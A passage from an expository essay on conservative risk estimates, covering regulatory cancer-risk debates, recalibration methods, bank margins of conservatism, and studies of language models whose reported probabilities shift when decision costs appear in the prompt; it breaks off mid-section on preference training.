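A high estimate of risk is cautious only if the user responds to it by taking less risk. Elkan discusses a lender who gains 1 if a customer repays and loses 5 if the customer defaults. This lender should lend whenever the risk of default is below one in six. If a model reports a 28% chance that a company will default when the true chance is 2%, the lender will refuse the loan, which avoids a risk but gives up an expected profit of 0.88.

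A short seller borrows the company's shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. Suppose the seller makes $90 on each share if the company defaults, and otherwise loses $10 to borrowing fees and a rise in the price. The bet is worth making if the chance of default is above 10%. At the true chance of 2%, the seller should expect to lose $8 a share. But at the reported 28%, the same estimate that led the lender to hold back, the seller expects to make $18 a share and so makes the bet.

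No single shift in the probability of default can protect both the lender and the short seller, because the lender loses more from underestimating the risk and the short seller loses more from overestimating it. The same conflict can arise between doctors who use one model for different decisions. An inflated probability of cancer is cautious if it leads to another scan, but much less so if it leads straight to major surgery. Designers who call a model cautious therefore need to say which action the caution is meant to prevent.

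### Unequal caution distorts priorities

Users who compare several risks face a further problem if the designers inflated some estimates more than others. The economists Nichols and Zeckhauser raised this objection to American regulators in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986). They criticised agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for using plausible upper bounds instead of best estimates of cancer risk, and argued that this practice could make the public less safe.

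Their simplest example has two substances, A and B. A is twice as risky as B, but the agency overstates A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. If B's true risk is 1, the agency will report 4 for A and 10 for B. It is then likely to regulate B more strictly, although A is more dangerous. If the substances are substitutes, banning B will also lead people to use more of A.

Small choices can add up to large differences in how much risks are exaggerated. An agency may multiply estimates of emissions, exposure and the harm from each unit of exposure, choosing a cautious value for each. Nichols and Zeckhauser calculate that doubling each of five factors makes the final estimate 32 times too high. The least understood risks tend to be exaggerated most, because they leave the most room for cautious assumptions.

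The EPA's 1985 decision to reduce lead in petrol is a real example of unequal caution. Critics worried that the change would increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had estimated the risk from benzene by extrapolating from workers with exposures more than 1,000 times higher than the public's, but its estimate of deaths from lead counted only white men aged 40 to 59, the group with the best data. Comparing the two estimates therefore favoured controlling benzene. In this case the bias was too small to change the priority, because the EPA estimated that reducing lead might prevent 5,000 deaths a year, against fewer than four cancers a year from benzene at service stations.

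Rebalancing can produce the same distortion in medical models. Suppose a hospital has separate models for two equally serious diseases, one with a base rate of 20% and one with a base rate of 1%. Balancing the classes gives positive cases a weight of 4 in the first model and 99 in the second. The models will then report 31% for a patient with a 10% risk of the common disease and 67% for a patient with a 2% risk of the rare one. A doctor who goes by the higher report will see the wrong patient first, and the error won't show up in either model's AUROC.

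Some people defended higher cancer estimates by arguing that cancer is an especially bad way to die. Nichols and Zeckhauser replied that regulators could give more weight to cancer deaths when they set policy, without exaggerating how many would occur. The same argument supports putting caution in the decision threshold rather than in the model's estimates.

The risk analyst Adam Finkel defended cautious assessment in 1989, although he agreed that it can distort priorities. He argued that critics notice the assumptions that raise risk estimates but overlook the omissions that lower them. Assessments at the time often ignored indirect exposure, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from hot shower water, and assumed that everyone was equally susceptible. He also cited a comparison, possible for only about two dozen substances, in which cautious extrapolation from animals agreed fairly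 well on average with cancer rates observed in people.

These are good reasons to doubt that the official figures were as exaggerated as critics claimed, but they don't justify building caution into the estimates. If people absorb a chemical in the shower, the best estimate should include that exposure whatever the costs of regulation. Even if the figures agree on average across substances, some may be far too high and others far too low, and errors of this kind distort priorities.

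Finkel also argued that many uncertain quantities have a long upper tail. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average radon level was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about 20% of homes exceeded it. An estimate that is probably too high may therefore still be a fair average. This is a strong argument against using the most likely value, but Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted regulators to use the mean, which includes the tail. If a chemical has a 90% chance of causing 1 cancer per 100,000 people and a 10% chance of causing 10, the mean is 1.9, almost twice the most likely value.

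Finkel's last objection is that best estimates also rank risks wrongly when the evidence is poor. That is true, and Nichols and Zeckhauser's proposal would not prevent these errors. But upper bounds add a systematic error by pushing the most uncertain risks towards the top of the list.

The two sides nearly agreed on a remedy. Both wanted scientists to report a range of possible risks with the probability of each, so that officials could choose openly how cautious to be. Finkel described such an analysis for the solvent methylene chloride. If the EPA had wanted an estimate with only a 5% chance of being too low, it might have had to raise its official figure by a factor of 1.5. Instead, the EPA had lowered the figure by a factor of 9.

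## Whether the caution can be taken out again

A model with built-in caution can still be useful to someone whose costs of error differ. The screening programme could have made the right referrals from the hospital's reports by moving its cut-off to 0.83. A new user only needs to find the report that corresponds to their own threshold on the true risk. This is easy if the developer recorded the weight, and usually possible with local data if not. But the user cannot make the right decision for every patient if the model gives the same report to patients who need different decisions and the user has no other way to tell them apart.

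### Dividing out a known weight

A weight of *w* multiplies every patient's odds, so a user who knows the weight can divide the odds by it:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{1}{w}\times\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $w(1-p)(1-q)$ gives $wp(1-q)=q(1-p)$. Collecting the terms in *p* gives $p\,(q+w(1-q))=q$, and so

$$p=\frac{q}{q+w(1-q)}.$$

With a weight of 19, a reported risk of 0.68 becomes 0.68/(0.68 + 19 × 0.32), which is the true risk of 10%. The user can then apply any threshold to the corrected figure.

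This repair is as good as any that relies on the reports alone. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best decision rule using only a model's reports replaces each report with the actual frequency of the outcome among cases with that report, then applies the user's own threshold. Moving the cut-off works equally well if the frequency never falls as the report rises.

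Corrected probabilities are still more useful than a moved cut-off. A cut-off of 0.83 suits only one decision by one user, but other users can reuse a corrected probability, including a lender who needs to multiply it by the size of a loan.

Users can undo other recorded distortions in the same way. An investor who knows that the designers halved every forecast or subtracted 2.5 percentage points from it can double it or add the points back. But the record may not match what the model does. Caplin and colleagues' X-ray networks followed the weighting formula closely, but Liu's tree ensembles did not, and dividing their odds by the weight would have made the reports much too low. Even a user who knows the weight should therefore check the corrected figures against some outcomes.

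### Estimating an unknown distortion

A user who doesn't know the weight can estimate the distortion from local cases with known outcomes. Two methods are common. Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the model's score. If the score is the log-odds of the report, the regression is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The user chooses the *a* and *b* that make the observed outcomes most likely. A training weight of *w* sets *a* to −ln *w*, or −2.94 for a weight of 19, and leaves *b* at 1. If *b* differs from 1, the reports are also too extreme or not extreme enough. The user converts the reports to log-odds because a regression on the raw report *q* cannot reproduce the effect of a weight exactly.

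Isotonic regression assumes only that the true risk never falls as the report rises. It sorts the cases by report and starts with each case's own outcome, 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it merges the two and gives both their average, and it repeats this until the values never fall. Suppose six patients, in order of report, turn out to be healthy, healthy, ill, healthy, ill and ill. The third and fourth are out of order, so the method merges them, and the corrected risks are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

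That example also shows the method's weakness, because two ill patients are too few to establish that everyone with such high reports is certain to be ill. Isotonic regression can correct a distortion of almost any shape, but it needs enough cases at every level of risk. Platt scaling needs fewer because it uses all the cases to estimate just two numbers, but it gives wrong answers if the distortion has a different shape from the curve it fits.

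A user can also search for the cut-off that would have given the lowest total cost of errors on the local cases, without recalibrating the probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that finding the right cut-off takes as much work as recalibrating, because both depend on the same calibrated probabilities. The search is also unstable at low thresholds. A threshold of 2% implies a cost ratio of 49, so one ill patient with an unusually low reported probability can lower the cut-off even if that flags as many as 48 more healthy people.

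### How many cases a 2% threshold needs

Suppose a user wants to act at a true risk of 2% and has found a cut-off that seems to correspond to it. To check the cut-off directly, the user can look at people whose reports are close to it and count how many are ill. The usual formula for the margin of error in a proportion gives the number of people required:

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.02\times0.98}{0.01^2}\approx750.$$

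With about 750 cases, the user could estimate a risk of around 2% at the cut-off to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Only about 15 of those people would be ill. Halving the margin of error to half a point takes about 3,000 cases. All of these cases must come from people near the cut-off. If one person in ten has a report that close, the user must follow up 7,500 people for the rougher estimate and 30,000 for the finer one.

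A small sample can mislead. If 100 people each have a 2% risk of being ill, there is a 13% chance that none of them is, and a user who saw no illness might conclude that the cut-off was far too low. Ruling out a 2% risk with 95% confidence takes about 150 people, none of them ill.

Assuming that the distortion is a single weight, *w*, greatly reduces the number of cases needed, because every case then helps to estimate it. When the illness is rare, the standard error of ln *w* is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of ill people, so about 23 ill people are enough to estimate the weight to within a factor of 1.5. Where 2% of people are ill, that means following up about 1,200. A user who aimed for a threshold of 2% would then probably act at one between 1.3% and 3%.

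Whether that is precise enough depends on what the remaining error costs. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that, for each person on the wrong side of the cut-off, the expected loss is

$$(c_{FP}+c_{FN})\times|\text{actual risk}-t|.$$

The screening programme's mistake fits this formula. Its costs were 1 and 4 and its threshold was 20%, so wrongly referring a person with a 2% risk added 5 × 0.18, or 0.9, to the cost. Across the 9,000 people in the low-risk group, that came to 8,100. Wrongly referring the 800 people with a 10% risk added 0.5 each, or 400. The total of 8,500 equals the difference between the 9,660 that the programme's rule cost and the 1,160 that the correct rule would have cost.

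Small errors in the cut-off therefore do little harm, because the people on the wrong side of it have risks close to the threshold. If a user acts at 1.3% instead of 2%, each person wrongly referred adds at most about a third of the harm of an unnecessary referral. Large errors do more harm, but a few hundred cases can reveal them. If the model reports a 28% risk for 300 people whose true risk is 2%, it predicts 84 illnesses and about 6 occur.

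The follow-up has to include people below the cut-off. If only those referred get a diagnosis, the user learns nothing about the rest and cannot tell whether the cut-off should be lower.

### Caution or a higher base rate

A user without outcome data cannot tell a weight from a higher base rate, because both multiply the odds. A cautious model with a weight of 19 and a base rate of 2% gives each patient the same report as an unweighted model with a base rate of 28%.

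Collecting more reports does not help. The screening programme's 10,000 reports average 32%, so they would be calibrated in a population where 32% of people were ill. If the programme divides the odds by 19, the reports average 3.4% and would be calibrated in a population where 3.4% were ill. Any other divisor would also produce reports that are calibrated for some population.

The programme can correct the reports if it knows the overall rate of illness and assumes that the distortion multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. If a disease registry shows that 3.4% of such people are ill, the programme can look for the number to divide the reported odds by so that the resulting probabilities average 3.4%. That number is 19. The programme doesn't need individual outcomes, and it doesn't need to know how much of the 19 came from caution and how much from an outdated base rate, because dividing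 by 19 corrects both.

The distinction matters when no reliable base rate exists, as with a new disease or a new kind of loan. A high report might be the best available estimate, which the user should keep, or it might be raised by caution on behalf of someone else, which the user should remove. A user with access to the model can measure the caution by changing only the costs, as in the earlier test, but this doesn't show whether the remaining estimate is right. A user who receives only the reports has to ask the developer how much caution they include.

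### Reports that no longer distinguish between cases

The formula for removing a weight works only on exact reports. Many systems display probabilities to two decimal places. With a weight of 99, a true risk of 0.70 becomes 0.996 and a true risk of 0.90 becomes 0.999, and these systems show both as 1.00.

| Report shown with *w* = 99 | True risks that produce it |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.98% to 1.02% |
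| 0.90 | 7.9% to 8.8% |
| 0.98 | 28% to 40% |
| 0.99 | 40% to 67% |
| 1.00 | 67% and above |

A user who wants to act at a risk of 50% cannot do so with these reports, because the model reports 0.99 for patients on both sides of that threshold. Recalibration would replace the 0.99 with these patients' average risk, which might be 50%, but it could not separate the patients at 40% from those at 67%.

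How much the rounding harms a new user depends on their threshold. Around a report of 0.50, each step of 0.01 corresponds to about 0.04 percentage points of true risk. Someone with a threshold of 1% therefore gets much finer distinctions from these rounded reports than from estimates of the true risk rounded to the nearest percentage point. Rounding loses information at the top of the scale, so it harms users who worry less about missed cases than the designers did.

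Often the user can fix this by asking the developer for the unrounded numbers. If the developer no longer has them, or if a floor or cap is part of the model, the user can only treat everyone at the limit alike. The models described earlier that output only 0 or 1 are the extreme case. They keep only one decision for each patient, based on the designers' costs of error, and the user cannot change it by choosing a different threshold.

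### Caution that varies between cases

So far, patients with the same true risk have received the same report. Suppose instead that designers, especially worried about missing illness in older patients, give ill patients over 65 a weight of 19 and younger ones no extra weight. A report of 68% now means a 10% risk for an older patient and a 68% risk for a younger one. A user with a threshold of 20% should refer only the younger patient, but any cut-off on the report treats them alike. The reports also rank some patients in the wrong order. An older patient with a 20% risk gets a report of 83%, while a younger patient with a 70% risk gets a report of 70%.

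Recalibrating everyone together doesn't help much. If the two groups are equally common at that report, the corrected figure is 39% for both, and the user refers them all. The reports now match the observed frequencies on average but are wrong for every individual. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this variation in true risk among people with the same report the grouping loss, and they show that no rule based on the reports alone can remove the harm it does. They also derive upper and lower bounds on that harm. In experiments with language tasks, they used the bounds to identify where further training would improve decisions more than recalibration alone.

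If the user can see what the caution depends on, they can correct each group separately. Here the user would divide the odds by 19 for older patients and leave the other reports alone. If the weights are unknown, the user needs enough local outcomes in each group to estimate the corrections, which can double the data required. With many overlapping groups, multicalibration adjusts the reports until they are calibrated within each group. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found it a less demanding alternative to retraining.

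If the caution depends on something the user cannot see, such as which expert labelled which training case, the user can't make these corrections, and the strong claim is nearly true. Recalibration still lets the user make the best possible use of the reports, but it cannot recover the distinctions that uneven caution has blurred.

A milder problem arises when the true risk falls as the report rises over part of the range, so that patients with a report of 0.6 are ill less often than patients with a report of 0.4. No single cut-off is right for such a model. Recalibration can still work if the method can assign a lower risk to a higher report. Isotonic regression cannot, because it assumes that risk never falls as the report rises, so the user would have to estimate the frequency of illness separately for each range of reports.

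### How banks keep the caution separate

Banks routinely convert cautious probabilities into neutral ones, because they use a borrower's probability of default for two purposes. One is to calculate how much capital they must hold against unexpected losses. Supervisors care more about underestimates here, since a bank with too little capital may fail. The other is to report expected losses in their accounts, where an error in either direction misleads investors.

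Capital rules and accounting rules therefore treat caution differently. European Union law requires banks that use their own models for capital to add "a margin of conservatism that is related to the expected range of estimation errors" (quoted in Casellina, Landini and Uberti, *The Estimation Risk and the IRB Supervisory Formula*, 2021). The international standard, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *IRB approach*, also sets a minimum probability of default of 0.05% for companies and other banks, but exempts loans to governments. The accounting standard IFRS 9 instead requires expected losses to be "an unbiased and probability-weighted amount", according to the Global Public Policy Committee's *The implementation of IFRS 9 impairment requirements by banks* (2016), a guide from the six largest accounting networks.

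A bank that recorded only the cautious figure would have trouble meeting both requirements. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for EU banks, therefore asks them to build the figure in stages. Under its *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), a bank first looks for anything that might bias its estimate and corrects for it as far as possible. The correction may raise or lower the figure, and the result is the "best estimate". The bank then adds a margin, the sum of three parts, for the uncertainty that remains.

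| Category | Uncertainty the margin covers | Size of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | Faulty data or methods, such as missing dates of default | Zero or more, and the bank may remove it after fixing the fault |
| B | Changes that past data do not reflect, such as new lending standards | Zero or more, and the bank may remove it once the problem is resolved |
| C | The general error of estimating from limited data | Always above zero |

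Banks must document how they calculated each margin of caution and report the categories separately within the bank. Suppose the best estimate of a group of borrowers' probability of default is 1.00%, and the margins are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15 percentage points. The capital calculation uses 1.30%, and anyone who wants the best estimate can subtract 0.30 percentage points. On a €1 million loan where the bank would lose 40% after a default, the expected loss is €4,000 with the best estimate and €5,200 with the capital figure.

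Unlike a training weight, the margin's size depends on how uncertain the bank is, not on a cost ratio. The margin is still a form of caution, since it can only raise the figure, and it does so because underestimating defaults is the more serious error for capital.

Separate records also deal with two of the harder problems above, uneven caution and the floor. The bank sets a larger margin for a group of loans with poor data, so a safer group may rank as riskier in the capital figures. Subtracting each group's margin restores the order. The floor raises a borrower with a best estimate of 0.02% and a margin of 0.01 percentage points to 0.05% in the capital formula, along with every safer borrower. The bank can't recover the 0.02% from the 0.05%, but it doesn't need to if it kept the original figure.

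Recording the margin does not prevent double counting elsewhere in the capital rules. Casellina and colleagues note that the Basel Committee set the formula's confidence level at 99.9%, instead of the more usual 99% or 99.5%, partly to protect against errors in banks' estimates. The EU's margin covers the same errors. They suggest that the EU either considered the higher confidence level insufficient or wanted 99.9% as the actual target. De Jongh, Verster and colleagues (2017) likewise argue in *A Critical Review Of The Basel Margin Of Conservatism Requirement* that overlapping demands for conservatism leave banks and regulators confused about what the margin should cover.

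### How well the conversion works

To convert the capital figure into the accounting one, a bank has to remove the margin and then adjust the long-run average probability of default for current conditions and forecasts. This adjustment resembles a change of base rate, since the same borrower is less likely to default in a boom than in a recession.

The EBA's *Final Report on IFRS9 implementation by EU institutions* (2023) describes how banks made the conversion at the end of 2021. Only about a third of the banks started from their capital probabilities. Most of the others used the capital models only to rank or group borrowers, or made little use of them. All 21 banks that described their adjustments added economic forecasts, 20 converted the figure to current conditions, and 17 removed margins, floors or other regulatory additions. At the other four, any margin in the capital figure would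 have carried over into accounts that are meant to be unbiased.

More recent figures show the combined effect of these steps. In its June 2026 comparison of banks' models, the EBA (2026) used December 2024 data to divide each bank's average accounting probability by its average capital probability.

| Type of loan | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies other than small firms | 56% | 81% | 112% |
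| Home mortgages | 44% | 63% | 91% |
| Credit cards and similar | 51% | 90% | 111% |
| Small businesses, secured on property | 42% | 60% | 79% |

*Companies and small businesses here are those whose banks use the advanced version of the capital approach.*

The accounting figure is usually lower, as it should be if banks remove the margin. But the ratio does not measure the margin alone, because it also reflects the floor and the change to current conditions. In about a quarter of cases the accounting figure was higher, which the EBA thinks may be because that figure is more sensitive to the economy. Only a bank's own records can show how much of the difference between the two figures came from each step.

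The EBA found that the capital figures were higher on average than the default rate over ten years for every type of loan, which is some evidence that they are cautious. The figures also varied widely among banks with similar default rates, and the EBA lists inconsistent margins as one possible reason. A margin also doesn't guarantee that a figure is high enough. Supervisors judged about 10% to 13% of banks' risk estimates in several portfolios to be too low without good reason, but rarely judged more than 5% of them to be too high.

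The same comparison shows how a floor can hide differences between banks. Capital rules required banks to assume that they would lose at least 10% of a mortgage after a default. Many banks' accounting estimates, which have no such floor, were below 10%. Anyone who saw only the capital figures would have thought these banks expected the same loss, although their own estimates differed.

Banks may also put caution back into the accounts after taking out the margin. The EBA reported in 2023 that almost all of them made manual adjustments, called overlays, for risks they thought their models missed, at first mainly from the pandemic. Overlays made up 26% of expected losses on larger companies on average, and over half in some portfolios. An overlay might reflect an honest belief that defaults are about to rise, in which case it belongs in an unbiased estimate, or it might reflect prudence. An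 outsider can't tell which from the amount alone, just as a high report could come from either a weight or a high base rate. The EBA found that some banks justified overlays with only broadly defined risks, which makes the reason for an overlay harder to judge.

In a February discussion paper, the EBA (2026) said that banks calculate the margin for general estimation error in very different ways, and that some methods give counterintuitive or excessive results for loans that rarely default. Much of the difficulty comes from scarce data. To be 95% confident that the true default probability is no higher than 0.05% a year, a bank would need to observe about 6,000 loans for a year each without a single default. The EBA is considering a standard method for this margin and an optional simpler one for the other two. Standard margins would make banks easier to compare, but banks would still have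 to keep even a simple margin separate from the best estimate to use that estimate in their accounts.

The most direct test of the arrangement is to compare the accounting probabilities with later defaults, since unbiased estimates should be too high about as often as they are too low. In one such comparison, the accounting probabilities for most banks were well above default rates in 2021, but government support during the pandemic had kept defaults unusually low. Banks are supposed to run these tests themselves, but the EBA (2023) said that the tests varied considerably in scope and quality, and that banks did not always act when the results showed their estimates were poor predictors.

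## Whether language models keep their estimates fixed when the costs change

Unlike a conventional risk model, a language model can receive a user's costs in the same prompt as the evidence, and those costs may influence the probability it reports. If they do, a record of the training weight won't be enough to correct the reports, because the distortion can change with every prompt. Researchers can check for this effect with the second step of the test for built-in caution, which changes only the stated costs.

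### Code reviewers under a tenfold penalty

In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four language models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 (run in OpenAI's Codex tool). The models reviewed patches (proposed changes to a program) and estimated the probability that each patch would fail the project's automated tests. The researchers collected 720 patches for 360 reported problems in Python projects, with one passing and one failing patch for each problem.

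In the main comparison, each prompt asked for both the probability that the patch would fail and a decision to accept or reject it. One version set the cost of either error at 1 and the rejection threshold at a probability of 0.5. The other raised the cost of accepting a failing patch to 10 and lowered the threshold accordingly to 1/11, or about 0.091. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, including the "warning" or "clear" signal from a separate monitoring model and the instruction to assume that half of all patches fail. The reviewers therefore had no reason to change their estimates.

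They changed them anyway. The table gives the results in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Reviewer | Average size of the change | Average change, counting rises and falls | Size beyond repeat noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.8 | −6.8 | 2.0 (−2.7 to 6.6) |
| Grok | 13.6 | +0.1 | 3.8 (1.3 to 6.6) |
| Mistral | 16.9 | −7.9 | 6.8 (4.7 to 9.5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.3 | −9.6 | 4.9 (2.9 to 6.9) |

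*The first column uses 400 pairs of prompts per reviewer, the second a controlled set of 160, and the third 40 cases with repeated calls.*

The first column overstates the influence of the costs, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. When Kudum and colleagues repeated the same prompt, the reports moved by about 5 to 15 points on average. DeepSeek's reports varied so much that the effect of the costs could be zero. For the other three reviewers, the change was clearly larger than this variation.

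More surprisingly, three of the reviewers gave lower probabilities of failure, on average, when failures carried a larger penalty. Grok's average barely moved, because its rises and falls cancelled out. Built-in caution with a weight of 10 would instead raise a report of 0.5 to 0.91. A user who treated the penalty as a training weight and divided the odds by 10 would make most of these reports worse.

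The reviewers did respond sensibly to information that should affect an estimate. When the researchers kept the costs equal but lowered the stated failure rate from 50% to 10%, the reported probabilities fell by 9 to 24 points on average.

Mistral sometimes reported the threshold itself as its probability. When the monitoring signal was "clear", it reported exactly the printed threshold of 1/11 in 37 of 80 cases, but never gave that number in the matching equal-cost prompts. With a penalty of 20 and a threshold of 1/21, it reported 1/21 in 18 of 40 cases. Whenever it reported the threshold, it rejected the patch, as the prompt required when the two were equal. Kudum and colleagues could not tell whether Mistral had copied the number, drifted towards it, or chosen to reject and then produced a probability to fit. In any of these cases, the report reveals only the decision, so a user with a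 different threshold cannot recover an estimate from it, just as they could not from a model that outputs only 0 or 1.

The cost and the threshold always changed together, so the experiment also cannot show which of them changed the reports. A designer who wanted to keep the costs in the prompt would need to know this, because leaving out the printed threshold might be enough to prevent the copying.

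### What the changed reports cost

To measure the harm, Kudum and colleagues applied one rule to both sets of probabilities for the same patches. The rule rejects a patch if its probability of being bad is at least 1/11. The next table gives the average loss per problem. Rejecting both patches gives a loss of 1 for the good patch, and accepting both gives a loss of 10 for the bad one.

| Reviewer | Reviewer's own decisions | Rule applied to high-cost reports | Rule applied to equal-cost reports |
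|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.550 | 2.400 | 1.130 |
| Grok | 1.365 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Mistral | 2.480 | 2.440 | 1.010 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.740 | 3.530 | 1.080 |

Every reviewer's losses fell when the probabilities came from the equal-cost prompt. Failure to follow the rule explains little of the difference, since the decisions of Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5 matched their reported probabilities 88% to 98% of the time. The high-cost prompt led reviewers to report probabilities below 1/11 for too many failing patches. GPT-5.5 lost the most under the penalty, although it had given the most accurate probabilities when the prompt mentioned no costs. A user therefore cannot assume that a model that estimates well without costs in the prompt will still do so when they are included.

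The equal-cost reports were better mainly because they led to almost no approvals. The rule accepted at most 2.25% of patches, and no reviewer beat a policy of rejecting everything because the estimates were too weak. Even after Kudum and colleagues recalibrated reports from prompts without costs, the Brier scores were between 0.22 and 0.25, and a constant report of 0.5 would have scored 0.25 on these patches. The experiment shows that stating a high penalty can damage the estimate, but it doesn't show that removing the penalty from the prompt makes the reviewer useful to someone who faces that penalty.

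Kudum and colleagues also built a separable design. The reviewer estimated the risk without seeing any costs, and ordinary code recalibrated the estimate, combined it with the monitoring model's score and applied the threshold. At equal costs, this system accepted 58% to 68% of patches and lost 0.69 to 0.85 per problem. At a penalty of 10, it accepted none. Its average loss at equal costs was 0.07 lower than for recalibrated reviewers working alone. Those reviewers had not seen the costs either, so the improvement measures the value of a second model's opinion. The comparison in the table is better evidence for separation.

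### Measuring a shift against noise

The training study by Yamin and colleagues, the source of the earlier example of a student who might drop out, covers 20 subjects, including loan default, hospital readmission and machine failure. The researchers wrote 10 cases for each subject and tested six small open models, three from Google's Gemma 4 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family.

They first gave each model the evidence alone, asked for the probability five times, and used the average as the model's reference estimate. In a new conversation, they gave it the same evidence with a decision to make, and asked for a probability and an action. The cost ratio ranged from 0.1 to 10, and the decision came in eight forms, such as buying insurance, placing a bet or choosing between a flat fee and a payment that depends on the outcome. No prompt stated the threshold, so the models could not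 copy it as Mistral had.

Belief distortion is the average absolute difference between the probability reported with the decision and the reference estimate. It would be above zero even for a model that ignored the costs, because answers vary from one call to the next. Let $\sigma_C$ be the standard deviation of a single report with the decision, and $\sigma_A$ that of a single report without it. Averaging five reports divides their variance by five, so noise alone gives the difference a variance of $\sigma_C^2+\sigma_A^2/5$. If the noise follows a normal distribution, its average absolute size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected distortion from noise alone is therefore

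$$\text{floor}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_C^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{5}}.$$

Independent errors add as squares, so Yamin and colleagues remove the floor in the same way:

$$\text{excess}=\sqrt{\text{distortion}^2-\text{floor}^2}.$$

They set the excess to zero if the distortion is below the floor. If both standard deviations are 0.10, the floor is about 0.087. A measured distortion of 0.20 then leaves an excess of 0.18, whereas plain subtraction would leave 0.11.

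Kudum and colleagues used plain subtraction, so their figures may understate the effect of the costs. Applying the squared version to their 40 repeated cases gives shifts of about 7 to 11 points, instead of 2 to 7. The larger figures don't settle whether DeepSeek's shift was real, because that uncertainty comes from the small number of repeats.

In the study by Yamin and colleagues, the excess before any fine-tuning was 0.16 to 0.24 when the models gave only a short final answer and 0.10 to 0.27 when they reasoned step by step. Shifts of this size matter for decisions because two of the study's five thresholds were below 0.17.

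These numbers do not show whether the probabilities rose or fell, because the measure ignores the sign of the change. They also do not isolate the effect of the costs. A model that added 0.20 to every reported probability whenever the prompt mentioned a decision, regardless of the cost ratio, would have a distortion of 0.20.

Changing only the form of a prompt can disturb a model's probabilities. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, chosen to keep the error rate below 10%. The threshold still worked with a more formal prompt, which gave an error rate of 7.8%. With a prompt that asked for reasoning, the error rate rose to 20.3%, and the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. Yamin and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing short answers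 with short answers and reasoned answers with reasoned ones, but adding a decision still lengthens and changes the prompt. The code review experiment gives better evidence that the cost lines themselves matter, because its paired prompts differed only in those lines.

### Training a model to keep its estimate

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to keep their estimates fixed. Each training answer paired the model's own reference estimate, made from the evidence alone, with the action that had the lower expected cost at that estimate. If a model had put a student's risk of dropping out at 0.15, the correct answer was "0.15, intervene" when the costs implied a threshold of 0.091, and "0.15, hold" when they implied 0.167. Some models learned to give only this short answer, and others to write out their reasoning and the cost calculation first. The training also included prompts that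 asked only for a probability.

The researchers kept five subjects out of training. They also trained each model eight times, leaving out two forms of decision each time. In some runs, these were the only two of their kind, such as insurance and intervention, which both involve accepting a definite loss to avoid a possible one. In other runs, a similar form stayed in the training data.

Short-answer training reduced the excess distortion to between 0.02 and 0.12 for every model. The improvement carried over almost fully to new forms of decision, where the excess was at most 0.02 higher, but less well to new subjects, where it was two to three times as high as in familiar ones.

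Before training, between a quarter and a half of the actions the models chose in short answers contradicted the probabilities they reported. Short-answer training lowered this rate for every model. In new subjects, the rate was within 3 percentage points of the rate in familiar ones for five models, and lower for the sixth. But when a whole class of decisions was new, 16% to 43% of the actions still contradicted the reported probabilities.

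Someone who applies the threshold in code needs only the model's probability, so an unfamiliar way of describing the costs would do little harm. A new subject is a greater risk. A hospital that trained a model on readmissions should check again whether its estimates stay fixed when the costs change before using it for a different illness.

Training with written reasoning produced the most consistent actions. Three of the larger models made errors on fewer than 2% of familiar decisions after this training. It was less reliable at keeping the probability fixed. For Gemma 12B and Qwen 9B, the two largest models, step-by-step prompting without fine-tuning worked about as well.

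In a second experiment, an irrelevant detail of similar length replaced one or both costs in half of the prompts. Without both costs, the model had no threshold to apply, so the right response was to report the probability, identify what was missing and take no action. A model that passes to a new user may often lack this cost information. Untrained models giving short answers correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, the figure was 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others.

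The trained models were worse at making the decision when both costs were present. The researchers therefore used one model to check for missing costs and report the probability, and passed complete cases to another that specialised in decisions. This combination gave the best overall accuracy for five of the six models (88% to 99%), and the estimates lost little stability.

This training does not make the estimates correct, because it uses no outcomes. It preserves whatever estimate a model gives from the evidence alone. If earlier training had built caution into that estimate, the model would learn to repeat the cautious figure whatever the costs. Its reports would fail the first step of the test for built-in caution and pass the second. Most of the models in the emergency triage study gave poorly calibrated probabilities, and this training could make such errors consistent across costs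 without reducing them.

### How preference training can move an accurate estimate

Training can also distort probabilities when the prompt contains no costs. Developers often train language models on comparisons, in which a judge says which of two outputs is better. A common way to learn from them is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a positive score and assumes that an option's chance of winning is its share of the two scores. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, studied what happens when the scores are also the model's probabilities. For a winning outcome *w* and a losing outcome *l*, the training penalty is

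$$-\log\frac{p(w)}{p(w)+p(l)}.$$

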